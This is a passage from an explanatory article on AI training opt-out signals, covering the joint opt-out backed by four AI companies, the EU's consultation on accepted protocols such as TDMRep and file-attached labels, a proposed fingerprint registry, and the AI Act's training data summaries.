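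The same lines will have slightly different effects at different companies. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google they will also stop Gemini from using a page to support its answers. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so websites that rely on those tags will lose their protection unless they switch. The proposal has no matching signal for search, although Google and Microsoft control nearly all of that market. An agreed standard could have settled such differences, but website owners might have waited years for it.

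### The EU's list of accepted protocols

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting robots.txt, including later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. They must also follow other suitable protocols that standards bodies adopt or that emerge from an EU process. The Commission has been trying to draw up a list of these other protocols and would review it at least every two years, as CADE reported when the consultation opened.

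Efforts to agree on AI opt-out protocols have made little progress. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary from a picture-industry association, reports that the consultation examined seven protocols and found strong disagreement. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a blog run by CCIA, a technology trade association, reports that the first of two workshops, in June 2026, also ended in strong disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second.

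Rightsholders want more than robots.txt because only a website's operator controls that file. An illustrator whose drawing appears on a newspaper's site, or on a pirate site, can't edit the site's robots.txt. Two of the seven protocols appeal to rightsholders for this reason. TDMRep, which French publishers developed, lets rightsholders state their terms in more detail, and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group attaches the opt-out to the image file, so that it travels with the picture.

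In its article, CCIA objects that TDMRep is not a formal standard, that websites routinely strip opt-out data from files, and that anyone can alter it. It adds that developers could not reliably tell whether the person who opted out owned the work. If each country or industry had its own protocol, reading them all would burden small developers most. CCIA therefore wants the Commission to wait for the IETF.

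The technical objections are sound, but they don't make robots.txt more useful to the illustrator. Waiting for the IETF is also less attractive now that the group has missed two targets and four large companies have gone ahead with a signal it has not approved. The Commission is finishing a study of a third approach, a registry that recognises a work by a digital fingerprint of its content, even after someone has removed its labels. Creative Commons, the organisation behind a family of free licences, supports a common standard and an EU registry in *Key Issues* (2026), its response to a wider EU copyright consultation. It also complains that developers do not respect the existing tools. A registry would still have to check who owns each work, and a fingerprint may miss a heavily edited copy.

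Whichever signal the EU accepts, rightsholders will need a way to find out whether developers obey it. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but under the Commission's template the summary lists only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, or fewer for small companies. The owner of a small website may therefore have to ask the developer whether it scraped the site. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions but does not require them to.
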